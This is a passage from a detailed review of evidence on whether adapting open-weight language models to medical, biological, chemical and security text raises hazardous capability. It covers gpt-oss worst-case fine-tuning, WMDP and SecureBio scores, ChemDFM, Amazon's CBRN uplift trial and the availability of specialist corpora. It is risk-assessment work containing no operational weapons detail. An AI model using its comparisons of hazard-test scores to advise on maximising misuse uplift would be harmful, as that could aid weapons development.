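Here $x$ is the number of training tokens, $y_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the level the score approaches, and $\tau$ sets how quickly it approaches that level. The score reaches 90% of its total gain after $c_{90} = \tau \ln 10$ tokens. The median $c_{90}$ was 1.7 billion tokens for the judge's preferences and 3.5 billion for multiple-choice knowledge. By this formula, a model with the median knowledge curve would have made about 67% of its knowledge gain by 1.7 billion tokens.

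The difference in speed is uncertain. Only six of the eight models had knowledge curves that fitted well enough to compare, and in five of those six, preferences levelled off before knowledge did. The p-value was 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Other measurements support it, though. The judge's ratings for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while its ratings for factual accuracy kept rising, most clearly in the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. The team also measured the mix of words in the models' answers without a judge, and found that 90% of the shift in that mix had happened after a median of 1.9 billion tokens. A model trained only briefly on medical text may therefore sound more expert than it is. An evaluator who used such a judge to measure hazardous knowledge could mistake the change in tone for a gain in knowledge.

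The size of the knowledge gain depended heavily on the parent. Qwen2.5-7B gained the most in its family, but Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, barely changed on multiple-choice questions, and the judge slightly preferred its parent. On a German version of HealthBench with a sample of just 180 conversations, only Qwen2.5-7B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored above their parents. Most of these results are closer to those of Jeong and colleagues than the April study's results were.

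Qwen3-8B's flat score also fits the idea that newer parent models have less left to learn. But Qwen's developers do not disclose their training data, and the tests are translations of public English ones, so the data may have included the medical literature or the test questions. Either would leave little room for improvement.

### Biological reasoning models

Continued pretraining may help more when a model faces an unfamiliar kind of problem. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) covers more than 100 models that combine a language model with a second model for DNA, RNA or protein data. The main parents were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and a version of Google's Gemma 4 was used to check some results.

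To isolate the effect of continued pretraining, the team trained some copies of the two Qwen parents on general biology text from the web. They then gave copies with and without this extra pretraining the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In one task the models had to work out how a genetic variant leads to a disease, and in another they had to choose a promising drug target.

For each task, the team held back a group of unfamiliar problems, such as variants in molecular networks missing from the fine-tuning data. This mattered because fine-tuning alone can narrow a model's ability. On the DNA task, more fine-tuning raised the 1.7B model's accuracy on familiar networks from about 68% to 90%, but its accuracy on unfamiliar networks peaked at about 73% and then fell back to 68%.

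After fine-tuning, continued pretraining brought only modest gains on familiar problems, in line with the 1.6 points Jeong and colleagues found. But on unfamiliar DNA problems, the 1.7B model gained about 20 points after fine-tuning and 8 after reinforcement learning. The 4B model started from a higher score and gained less. Fesser and colleagues describe the benefit as larger after reinforcement learning, which seems to fit those two figures only if the 8 points come on top of the 20.

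Jeong and colleagues had no comparable test, because they tested their fine-tuned models on questions from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Their small gains and the 20-point gain could therefore both be accurate. If so, tests that resemble a model's fine-tuning data understate what continued pretraining adds, and a hazard evaluation would need some problems unlike that data.

The 20-point figure comes from one small model on one task. The team scored only final answers, so they cannot rule out that the models found shortcuts. They also did not train a control model on unrelated text, as Doll and colleagues did with random German web pages, so part of the gain may have little to do with biology.

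## OpenAI's worst-case biology test of gpt-oss

Flat scores on medical exams are weak evidence about a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. OpenAI tested that knowledge more directly in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (gpt-oss below). The company trained a copy further on biology to estimate the most a capable misuser could get from the model. On OpenAI's own tests, the trained copy scored slightly above the company's closed model o3 on one and below it on three. It generally matched or led other open-weight models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a medical model such as Meditron or BioMistral.

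### Purpose and tests

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that developers, who usually test only the version of a model they release, miss the main danger of open weights, which is that a determined attacker can download the model and train it further. They considered an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch.

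OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had judged o3 to be below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) separately addresses whether releasing the gpt-oss models, even if they fell below "High", would significantly advance the hazardous biological capabilities of open models.

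The team used four tests of its own, covering practical laboratory knowledge, errors in written protocols, troubleshooting of failed experiments, and long-form questions about biological threats. Most are harmless stand-ins for skills an attacker would need. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests, on virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and very advanced biology. The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

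### Results against o3 and other open models

| Test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form threat questions | Lower | Within the margin of all three |
| Troubleshooting | Lower | Significantly higher |
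| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

The one-point lead over o3 is effectively a tie, because Wallace and colleagues report that some of their confidence intervals are several points wide. The trained copy beat the expert baseline on the long-form questions but did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

The released version of gpt-oss, tested without web browsing, stood out less. On most of the team's tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near its level.

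Many biology scores rose after the extra training, but the team attributes most of the improvement to factors other than new biological knowledge, including access to a web browser. The increase is therefore a poor measure of how much biology the model learned.

In the same study, Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss for cybersecurity. Its scores on professional-level hacking exercises rose only slightly, within the confidence intervals, whereas OpenAegis gained 28.5 points over its parent on CyberGym. They suggest that gpt-oss gained little because it had already been trained extensively to use tools. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, rather than gaps in security knowledge.

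### The case for minimal added risk

Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, but would not significantly advance it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

They raise an objection themselves: they gave no such training to the other open models, so they underestimated what a misuser could get from those. Let $G$ be the trained gpt-oss's score, $O$ another open model's score as released, and $g$ the points that the other model would gain from similar training. The difference between the two worst cases is then

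$$G - (O + g) = (G - O) - g$$

If $g$ is positive, the measured lead $G - O$ overstates how much gpt-oss adds. On SecureBio's tests, a gain of 3 to 5 points for DeepSeek R1 would remove the lead. The missing training therefore strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss adds little risk, but leaves the absolute risk from all these models less certain.

The conclusion is also weaker because a more skilled attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, which would raise $G$. The team acknowledges that its training data covered only some of the relevant skills and that its tools were simple.

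The ranking also depends on the choice of tests. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 models for protein designs and used prediction software to estimate how many of the results resembled plausible toxins. Among the open-weight models, gpt-oss had the highest rate, at 43.3%, followed by the earlier DeepSeek-V3 at 24.4%. With 631 requests, that gap is far outside the margin of about 5 points. But the test relies only on software predictions, so it doesn't show that anyone could make the proteins or that they would work.

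Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by the risk it adds. If five successive models each score 3 points higher than the last, the total rises by 15 points, even though no single release looks important.

### Whether more biology text would have helped

OpenAI did not test continued pretraining, and the study's two remarks about it point in different directions.

OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but not in that of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability. The two models still performed similarly on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues infer that someone trying to misuse gpt-oss may not gain anything quickly by training it on more biology text.

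This is weak evidence, because the models differ in other ways. Halving a dataset also leaves many facts in place, since common ones appear in more than one document. O'Brien and colleagues removed dual-use biology text much more thoroughly, and their models did have less knowledge of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that such filtering also made a model over ten times more resistant to learning hazardous biology through fine-tuning than safeguards added after pretraining did.

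OpenAI also lists as a limitation of the study that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge about the world than on reasoning, so further pretraining might add something that its method did not. The trained gpt-oss therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what continued pretraining could achieve.

### WMDP scores near the top of the scale

OpenAI's study does not report WMDP scores, but Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives them for gpt-oss and three other open-weight models. Code World Model (CWM) is a 32-billion-parameter model for programming. Meta also ran three of SecureBio's tests: the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT). The table gives accuracy with Meta's 95% intervals.

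| Model | WMDP biology | VCT, text only | HPCT | MBCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 27.3% ± 7.4 | 39.4% ± 8.6 | 41.8% ± 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 40.7% ± 8.3 | 48.1% ± 8.8 | 47.4% ± 6.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 25.7% ± 8.0 | 33.2% ± 8.7 | 38.5% ± 6.8 |
| CWM | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 23.8% ± 6.2 | 31.2% ± 7.8 | 32.7% ± 5.8 |
| Human experts | not given | 22.0% | 31.0% | 33.0% |

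A model that starts at 86.4% on WMDP can gain at most 13.6 points, and probably less if some of the remaining questions are faulty. It may still have more to learn than that figure suggests, because it guesses some answers correctly. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate $c$, its score is

$$s = k + (1-k)\,c$$

If the model's guesses are random ($c$ = 0.25), a score of 86.4% means that it can answer about 82% of the questions without guessing. But O'Brien and colleagues found that large models can pick the right option about half the time without seeing the question. With $c$ = 0.5, the same score means that the model can answer only about 73% without guessing.

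Learning a fifth of the missing answers would raise the score by 2.7 points, about the margin of error for an unpaired comparison of two models at this level. Specialist training would have to teach more than a fifth of them before WMDP could reliably detect the gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that contamination can inflate scores on tests like this one, so the starting score may be too high.

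Smaller parent models have more room to improve. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a common parent for medical models, scored 72.4% in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. A medical version would need to gain 14 points to match Llama 4 Maverick's score without medical adaptation, though Maverick is much larger and the two evaluations used different procedures.

SecureBio's tests distinguish strong models better than WMDP does. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss differ by only 0.1 points on WMDP, but gpt-oss leads by 13.4 points on VCT, which is more than the unpaired margin of error of about 11 points. In the format Meta used, a VCT question can have several correct statements, and a model gets credit only for choosing exactly the right set, so guessing rarely works.

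### No published hazard test of a medical model

No published study appears to compare Meditron, BioMistral or a later biomedical language model with its parent on WMDP or on a virology test like VCT. The closest result on virology comes from the exam-style MMLU virology section that Meditron's developers used, where no change exceeded the margin of error.

Existing safety tests of these models mostly concern harm to patients. Meditron did better than Llama 2 on the medical subjects in a test of truthfulness. Its developers also collected physicians' questions on topics such as self-harm, medical ethics and unverified treatments. These tests don't measure whether a model has learned anything hazardous, such as information about weapons.

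*HealthContradict* (2025) compares Meditron3-8B with its parent, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on conflicting health evidence. When the models had first answered correctly, misleading text changed Meditron's answer 31.9% of the time and its parent's 58.7%. That improvement is useful for a medical assistant, but the test measures how a model weighs evidence, not how much hazard-relevant knowledge it has.

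Without this comparison, there is no direct evidence that medical pretraining raised hazard-relevant knowledge, or that it didn't. The small gains in the medical retests make a large rise on WMDP seem unlikely, but those exams did not cover the more specialised material in research papers.

Comparing Meditron with Llama 2 on WMDP would be easy, because the questions are public and anyone can download both models. The biology part has enough questions to detect a gain of about 3 to 4 points.

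Using SecureBio's tests would be harder, because they are private and much smaller. The current text-only version of VCT has 107 questions, so two models scoring around 30% would need to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be distinguished from chance. Pooling VCT with HPCT and MBCT gives 407 questions and reduces that margin to between 5 and 7 points. A gain as small as the 1.6 points that Jeong and colleagues found on medical questions would still be too small to detect.

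### Newer open-weight models in 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) has the broadest recent comparison. The company tested its own model, Beam, and 12 other open-weight models on updated versions of SecureBio's tests, including World-Class Biology (WCB), which requires written answers to advanced research problems. For comparison, the last column gives the scores SecureBio measured in April 2026 for OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5.

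| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Beam | Best open model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | not comparable |
| HPCT | 100 | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) | 64.7% |
| MBCT | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
| WCB | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

GPT-5.5's published VCT score includes questions with images, so it doesn't belong in the text-only row. On the other three tests, the best open model is within about 5 points of GPT-5.5, but the unpaired margins of error are 10 to 14 points, so these results don't show which model is better. The version of HPCT may also have changed between April and November.

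All 13 open models beat the expert reference on HPCT and MBCT. Both tests consist of written questions, so these results don't mean that the models could replace an expert in a laboratory.

General open models seem to have improved considerably since gpt-oss. Kimi K3 scores 11.9 points higher on MBCT than the 47.4% Meta measured for gpt-oss, which exceeds the margin of about 10 points. Both evaluations used 200 questions and the same expert reference, though they may have differed in other ways. A biomedical model built on an older parent must therefore score higher than before to outperform general open models.

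Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical bioweapons-related task. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but the median in both groups was zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

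The trial is too small to support the company's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. One high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much either model added to ordinary research.

Several other 2026 evaluations measured models' willingness to answer instead of their knowledge. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, a US government institute, checked whether the model answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also measures refusals, in 52 models. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cybersecurity. On capability, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On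 safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks.

Neither Meta nor Reflection AI reports biology scores for a version of its model with further hazardous training. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but it plans to explore such training in future evaluations. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model with published results from a pre-release worst-case test of this kind. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such tests necessary for any open-weight release.

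## Chemistry models and chemical weapons risk

Chemistry has fewer adapted models than security or medicine, and their developers have compared them less carefully with the original models. ChemDFM, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is the main example of continued pretraining. It scores 34 to 43 percentage points higher on chemistry tasks than a general model of the same size, but much of that lead probably comes from fine-tuning and from the general model's trouble with the answer format. No chemistry model seems to have a published WMDP score. The best general open-weight models score 77% to 79% on the chemistry section of WMDP. A large controlled study of chemical attack planning found no clear benefit from using an AI model over a search engine.

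### ChemDFM

In *Developing ChemDFM as a Large Language Foundation Model for Chemistry*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Meta's original LLaMA-13B on 34 billion tokens from 3.9 million chemistry papers and 49 million tokens from 1,400 textbooks, with general text mixed in as replay. The chemistry corpus is nearly three-quarters the size of Meditron's, and textbooks make up only 0.14% of it. At the end of 2024, the survey *From Generalist to Specialist* described ChemDFM as the only chemistry language model its authors knew of that had been pretrained on a chemical corpus.

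The team then fine-tuned the model on 2.7 million chemistry examples and about twice as much general data. About 1 million of the chemistry examples were questions in ordinary language, mostly from school exams. The other 1.7 million were tasks involving molecules written in chemists' notation. General models handle this notation badly, partly because it looks like ordinary text but means something else. For example, the same two letters can stand for a company or a chemical element.

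Zhao and colleagues give no scores for ChemDFM's parent model, LLaMA-13B. They compared ChemDFM with Llama 2 13B Chat, a newer model that Meta had fine-tuned for conversation, and with OpenAI's GPT-4. The table averages each model's results within each group of tasks.

| Group of tasks | Llama 2 13B Chat | ChemDFM | Difference, points | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating between names and notations | 0.3% | 34.8% | +34.5 | 4.6% |
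| Designing a molecule from a description, exact match | 2.0% | 45.0% | +43.0 | 17.4% |
| Classifying molecules | 42.5% | 77.7% | +35.2 | 59.3% |
| Questions about reactions | 5.0% | 41.4% | +36.4 | 39.5% |

Most of the tests used 100 questions, so the unpaired margin of error for the difference between two models is up to 14 points. ChemDFM's leads over Llama 2 are much larger than that.

### How much the chemistry papers contributed

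Some of Llama 2's scores are too low to reflect its knowledge of chemistry. On a task that involves predicting whether a reaction gives a high yield, random guessing would score about 50%. Llama 2 scored 0.7%, so it must usually have failed to give a usable answer. ChemDFM scored 81.0%, and most of its 80-point lead comes from answering in the required form.

The classification tasks have a similar problem, because ChemDFM's lead over Llama 2 depends partly on the prompt. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%, and Llama 2's 42.5% is worse than guessing. When the team put eight worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 rose to 56.8% and ChemDFM fell from 77.7% to 77.0%, which reduced the lead from 35.2 points to 20.2.

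The fine-tuning data also resembles the tests. For the classification tasks and two of the four kinds of reaction task, the training and test data came from the same public collections, though the team split the classification data so that no core molecular structure appeared in both sets. For molecule design, the fine-tuning data included every description in PubChem, a large public database, and Zhao and colleagues describe no step to remove the test molecules.

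The team reports no results for LLaMA-13B with fine-tuning alone, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the 34 billion tokens of continued pretraining. Fine-tuning accounted for nearly two-thirds of the gain in the MiST experiment. Its share could be larger here because the tests depend heavily on notation that ChemDFM's fine-tuning covered.

Another of the team's tests depends more on chemical knowledge. They asked the models about chemistry papers from 2023, which ChemDFM could not have seen because its corpus ended in January 2022. They judged its answers more accurate and relevant overall than those of the other models, including GPT-4. But they give only a handful of examples and no score, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

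### ChemLLM, ether0 and Intern-S1

Shanghai AI Laboratory made ChemLLM by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter base model in two stages, without continued pretraining (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *ChemLLM*, 2024). The first stage used 1.7 million general questions and answers and produced an ordinary assistant, InternLM2-Chat-7B. The second stage added 7 million chemistry questions and answers, most of which the team made by fitting database records into sentence templates.

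Comparing the models before and after the second stage nearly isolates the effect of the chemistry data. Zhang and colleagues report a significant improvement on ChemBench, their own test of 4,100 multiple-choice questions. ChemLLM also outscored GPT-4 on six of the nine tasks. However, ChemLLM had been trained on the same nine kinds of task, and although the team removed duplicate questions, it would still benefit from that training. ChemLLM also beat the first-stage model on general knowledge and school mathematics, possibly in part because the second stage included more general data.

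*A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions* (2025) compares a chemistry model, ECNU-ChemGPT, with Qwen2, the model it was fine-tuned from. The score on university-level chemistry rose from 79.17% to 83.33%, which the paper calls a substantial improvement. Those percentages equal 19 and 20 correct answers out of 24, so if the test had only 24 questions, the 4.2-point gain represents one additional correct answer.

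The research organisation FutureHouse built ether0 from Mistral-Small-24B, a general model, using reinforcement learning and no added pretraining on chemistry text. Like OpenAegis in security, ether0 learned from tasks instead of documents. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) describes training on 640,730 problems in 375 tasks, with answers grounded in experimental results. A model can learn chemical facts from having its answers graded against a key, even if it is never shown the key. FutureHouse reports that ether0 outperforms general chemistry models, leading closed models and human experts at designing molecules, but that headline comparison does not include Mistral-Small-24B.

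*Intern-S1* (2025) describes a general model trained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data. This is over 70 times the size of ChemDFM's chemistry corpus, though it covers other sciences too. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that the model's successor went through continued pretraining on 6 trillion tokens of text and captioned images. The developers mainly compare Intern-S1 with other open and closed models, and these comparisons don't show how much the scientific text contributed. A general model at this scale may have been trained on far more chemistry than ChemDFM was, which blurs the distinction between general and specialist models.

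### Scores on the chemistry part of WMDP

None of these models seems to have a published WMDP score, but general models' scores are the baseline a chemistry model would have to exceed. The table combines evaluations from Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), Meta's report (May 2026) and Reflection AI's report (November 2026). Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models, but not its own ChemLLM.

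| Model | WMDP chemistry | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 78.9% | July 2025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 78.2% | November 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.5% | November 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 77% | November 2026 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.5% | May 2026 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% | May 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 69.4% | July 2025 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 65.9% | May 2026 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 65.0% | July 2025 |
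| Code World Model | 64.6% | May 2026 |
| Beam | 62.4% | November 2026 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 61.8% | July 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53.2% | July 2025 |

Meta's scores are based on only 408 questions, so each has a 95% interval of a little over 4 points either way, and a difference between two models has to exceed about 6 points to be statistically significant. Llama 4 Maverick's 3.2-point lead over gpt-oss is therefore not significant, but its 10.6-point lead over Qwen3-Coder is. Refusals hardly affect the ranking, because gpt-oss refused about seven questions (1.7%) and the other models in Meta's evaluation refused none.

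The highest open-weight score did not rise between July 2025 and November 2026, although open models improved a lot on SecureBio's harder biology tests in that period. One possible reason is that faulty or ambiguous questions keep any model from scoring much above 80%. Another is that Reflection AI scored the models by answer probabilities, so they could not work through a question before answering.

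When Shanghai AI Lab switched on reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B's score on this test rose from 54.7% to 61.8%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 60.3% to 67.2%. Both gains are about 7 points, just outside the unpaired margin, although the models had learned no new chemistry. Because ether0 reasons before it answers, an evaluator who compared it with a non-reasoning parent model could easily mistake this kind of gain for added hazardous knowledge.

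Every model that Shanghai AI Lab tested also beat the human expert baseline of 43.3%, which comes from two experts working without reference material. Their score shows that the questions cover more than two chemists can recall, but the test doesn't measure laboratory skill, which a chemist who scores 43% can still have.

An adapted model with an old parent would probably still trail the general models. Llama 3.1 8B would need to gain 23 points to match Llama 4 Maverick, and ChemDFM's parent is older still. The tests on which ChemDFM did well mostly measure work with molecular notation, and a 40-point gain on notation could accompany a large gain on WMDP or none. Running ChemDFM and its parent on the 408 questions would take little compute, but would reliably detect only gains of about 5 points or more.

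### Is knowledge the main barrier?

The argument for worrying about knowledge is that public information is scattered, and people without training can't easily tell which parts are correct or how they fit together. A language model can help with this. Shanghai AI Lab is particularly concerned that novices and highly skilled individuals could misuse chemical knowledge without a large laboratory.

The opposing argument is that correct answers from a model are not enough, because an attacker also needs materials and equipment, and must handle dangerous substances safely and avoid attracting attention. Shanghai AI Lab itself notes that earlier studies found that models of GPT-4's generation gave no significant benefit over internet access, although GPT-4 could already answer 60% to 75% of WMDP's questions.

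International controls also act mainly on materials and facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon. Member states declare certain chemicals and plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check them. These controls apply in the same way whether a person learned chemistry from a textbook or a language model, but plant inspections cannot control who downloads a model's weights.

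The two arguments partly talk past each other. Suppose that an attempt succeeds only if the attacker gets the knowledge right, with probability $k$, and overcomes the practical obstacles, with probability $m$. If the two are independent, the overall probability is

$$P = k \times m$$

Suppose $m$ is 10% and a model raises $k$ from 40% to 60%. The overall probability then rises from 4% to 6%. Strong practical barriers limit the increase to 2 percentage points, but this is still a 50% relative increase in risk. The small absolute change will reassure some readers, but perhaps not those who expect many attempts. A model could also raise $m$ by giving practical advice, which tests of chemical knowledge would miss.

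### Amazon's study of planning help

The most direct evidence comes from Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 137 participants in the chemical part had taken at least one college chemistry course but had not completed a chemistry degree. Of these, 45 used an unreleased Amazon model from the start. The other 92 had only internet search on the first day, and 45 of them returned on a second day to revise their plans with the model's help. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

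The team counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. The chemical plans did not meet this standard. Their scientific quality did not improve, although the non-scientific parts of revised plans did. Only the radiological plans met the standard, and Amazon reports that after further safety training and filtering the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

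Experts judged that 69% of the chemical plans written with the model contained instruction of at least expert quality, compared with 19% of the biological plans. They still put the average chance that a chemical plan would lead to a delivered weapon at 11%, below the threshold the team had derived from past attempts, so a lack of expert-level explanation does not seem to have been the obstacle. The average chance of mass casualties, however, exceeded its own threshold.

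This favours the view that practical barriers matter more, at least for people with little training, but the study has two statistical weaknesses. It could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Suppose that plan scores have a standard deviation of 20% of the scoring range. The standard error of the difference for new plans is then

$$SE = 20\sqrt{\frac{1}{45} + \frac{1}{92}} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

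The team also made its significance test stricter to account for the number of measures. With 30 measures, a difference would have to exceed about 11 points to be significant, so the study would miss a true benefit of 10 points more often than not.

The other weakness is that nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. Some of the improvement in the revised plans could therefore come from having more time, which would make the model look more helpful than it is.

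Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the success rates are expert judgements. The study also tested a general model rather than one adapted to chemistry, and deliberately excluded people with more advanced training. A trained chemist might get much more from a specialist tool like ether0 than these participants would, and neither Amazon's study nor WMDP measures that.

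## How much specialist text is public, and how much the parent model has already read

The adapted models covered so far trained mostly on public text, and their parents had probably trained on much of it already. Biomedicine has roughly 80 billion tokens of papers and abstracts that anyone can download in bulk. Security has reference catalogues of well under 1 billion tokens, plus a much larger, messier supply of web pages. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, hundreds of times more than either field's supply, so a general model could have trained on nearly all of it. A large specialist corpus may therefore add little, and restricting text that is already public would not remove the knowledge from existing models. The main recent proposal for controlling biological data covers only new data.

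### Biomedical text in tokens

Libraries count documents, so comparing their collections with a training corpus requires a conversion to tokens. Dividing the tokens in Meditron's corpus by its numbers of full papers and abstracts gives usable rates:

$$\frac{40.7 \text{ billion}}{4.9 \text{ million}} \approx 8{,}300 \text{ per paper} \qquad \frac{5.48 \text{ billion}}{15.7 \text{ million}} \approx 350 \text{ per abstract}$$

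The chemistry papers used to train ChemDFM averaged about 8,700 tokens each. BioMistral's figures imply only about 2,000 tokens per article, perhaps because its developers kept less of each one.

*Enhancing the SIB Literature Services (SIBiLS) with annotations to support biocuration* (Caucheteur, Flament and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.0 million records from MEDLINE, the core of the PubMed index, and 8.0 million full texts, mostly from PubMed Central. It dates these totals to both December 2024 and the end of 2025, so the current numbers are probably higher. Many PubMed records have no abstract. *A text mining and ontology-based approach using phenotypes to obtain relevant literature* describes a download of 36.6 million records, of which 69.2% had usable abstract text. Applying that share to the 40.0 million records gives 27.7 million abstracts.

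| Collection | Documents with text | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | 27.7 million | 9.7 billion |
| PubMed Central, full texts open to bulk download | 8.0 million | 67 billion |
| Preprints listed in Europe PMC | at most 0.86 million | at most 7 billion |

The preprint count comes from *A comparison of preprint search aggregators*, which found 858,887 records from 34 servers in October 2024. The estimate is an upper bound because some of those records may have no full text.

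The three rows add up to about 84 billion tokens, but they overlap. Many PubMed Central articles also have an abstract in PubMed, and many preprints later become journal articles. The conversion rate affects the total even more, since using BioMistral's rate would cut the PubMed Central estimate from 67 billion tokens to 16 billion.

S2ORC, a research corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, covers all academic fields. Its 2020 release had full text for 8.1 million papers, or about 67 billion tokens at Meditron's rate of tokens per paper. Its biomedical papers probably duplicate much of PubMed Central, so adding S2ORC to the total would count them twice.

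### Readable, downloadable and licensed

Anyone can read the 11.8 million articles that PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive, held in mid-2026, but only some are open to automated downloading. PubMed Central's *PMC Article Datasets* names four services that programs may use and prohibits systematic downloading by any other route. The 8.0 million full texts in the table equal about two-thirds of the mid-2026 total, but they were counted earlier, when the archive was smaller. Downloading them requires no payment or account, according to PubMed Central's *Accessing PMC Article Datasets Using Amazon Web Services*. Permission to read or download an article does not settle whether a company may train a model on it.

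Some of the downloadable articles are licensed for commercial use, some only for non-commercial use, and the rest have a custom licence or none that a program can identify. The library offered bulk packages sorted by licence until August 2026, but a developer who wants only commercially usable articles now has to filter for them. The consultancy Delta Think estimates in *How Open Is “Open” Over Time?* (2026) that permissive licences cover about 55% of open-access articles across all fields. If the same share held in PubMed Central, about 37 billion of the 67 billion tokens would be permissively licensed.

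Even a permissive licence may not mention training. The library's default terms for author manuscripts (the accepted versions that researchers deposit themselves) allow text mining and otherwise refer to fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence. Text mining usually means extracting facts or patterns from many documents. The terms do not specify whether it includes training a model and publishing the weights, and the library makes users responsible for complying with copyright. Europe PMC, the European counterpart, takes a similar position. In the forum thread *Licensing for text and data mining (TDM)*, which Stühmer (2026) started, the reply was that users may mine everything in the bulk download but remain responsible for copyright.

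The National Library of Medicine (2026) publishes the whole PubMed index, including abstracts, as 1,334 free files with daily updates. According to its terms, reproduced on a Hugging Face dataset page, some abstracts may be under copyright. bioRxiv (2020) offers the full text of its biology preprints in bulk for text mining, and it later extended the offer to its medical sister server, medRxiv (*An XML Repository of All medRxiv Articles is Now Available*, 2021).

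Paywalls affect the largest share of the literature. PubMed lists 40 million records, but only about a fifth as many full texts can be downloaded in bulk. University staff can read many of the others through subscriptions, but publishers differ on whether staff may also use software to mine the text. Cranfield University's *Publisher policies* lists one engineering society that allowed no mining in 2023 and other publishers that allow it for non-commercial purposes. According to Berkeley Lab's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, the lab's researchers can retrieve Elsevier's journals through the publisher's own interface for non-commercial purposes. Authors Alliance's *Text and Data Mining* notes that many works labeled open access still restrict machine use.

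A developer that follows all these terms therefore has a much smaller corpus than one that collects all the text it can access. A malicious user is unlikely to check a licence, so the terms have little effect on them.

### Why security developers report a shortage

Security has no equivalent of PubMed. Its best-organised public text is in catalogues such as the National Vulnerability Database, CWE and MITRE ATT&CK, and in technical standards. Anyone can download the catalogues, but they are small. RedSage's vulnerability records total 60 million tokens and average about 310 tokens each, slightly less than a medical abstract. Twice as many records would still hold only 120 million tokens, less than a five-hundredth of the estimate for PubMed Central. Standards add more text. The US agency NIST publishes its security guidance free of charge, but the international body ISO sells its standards.

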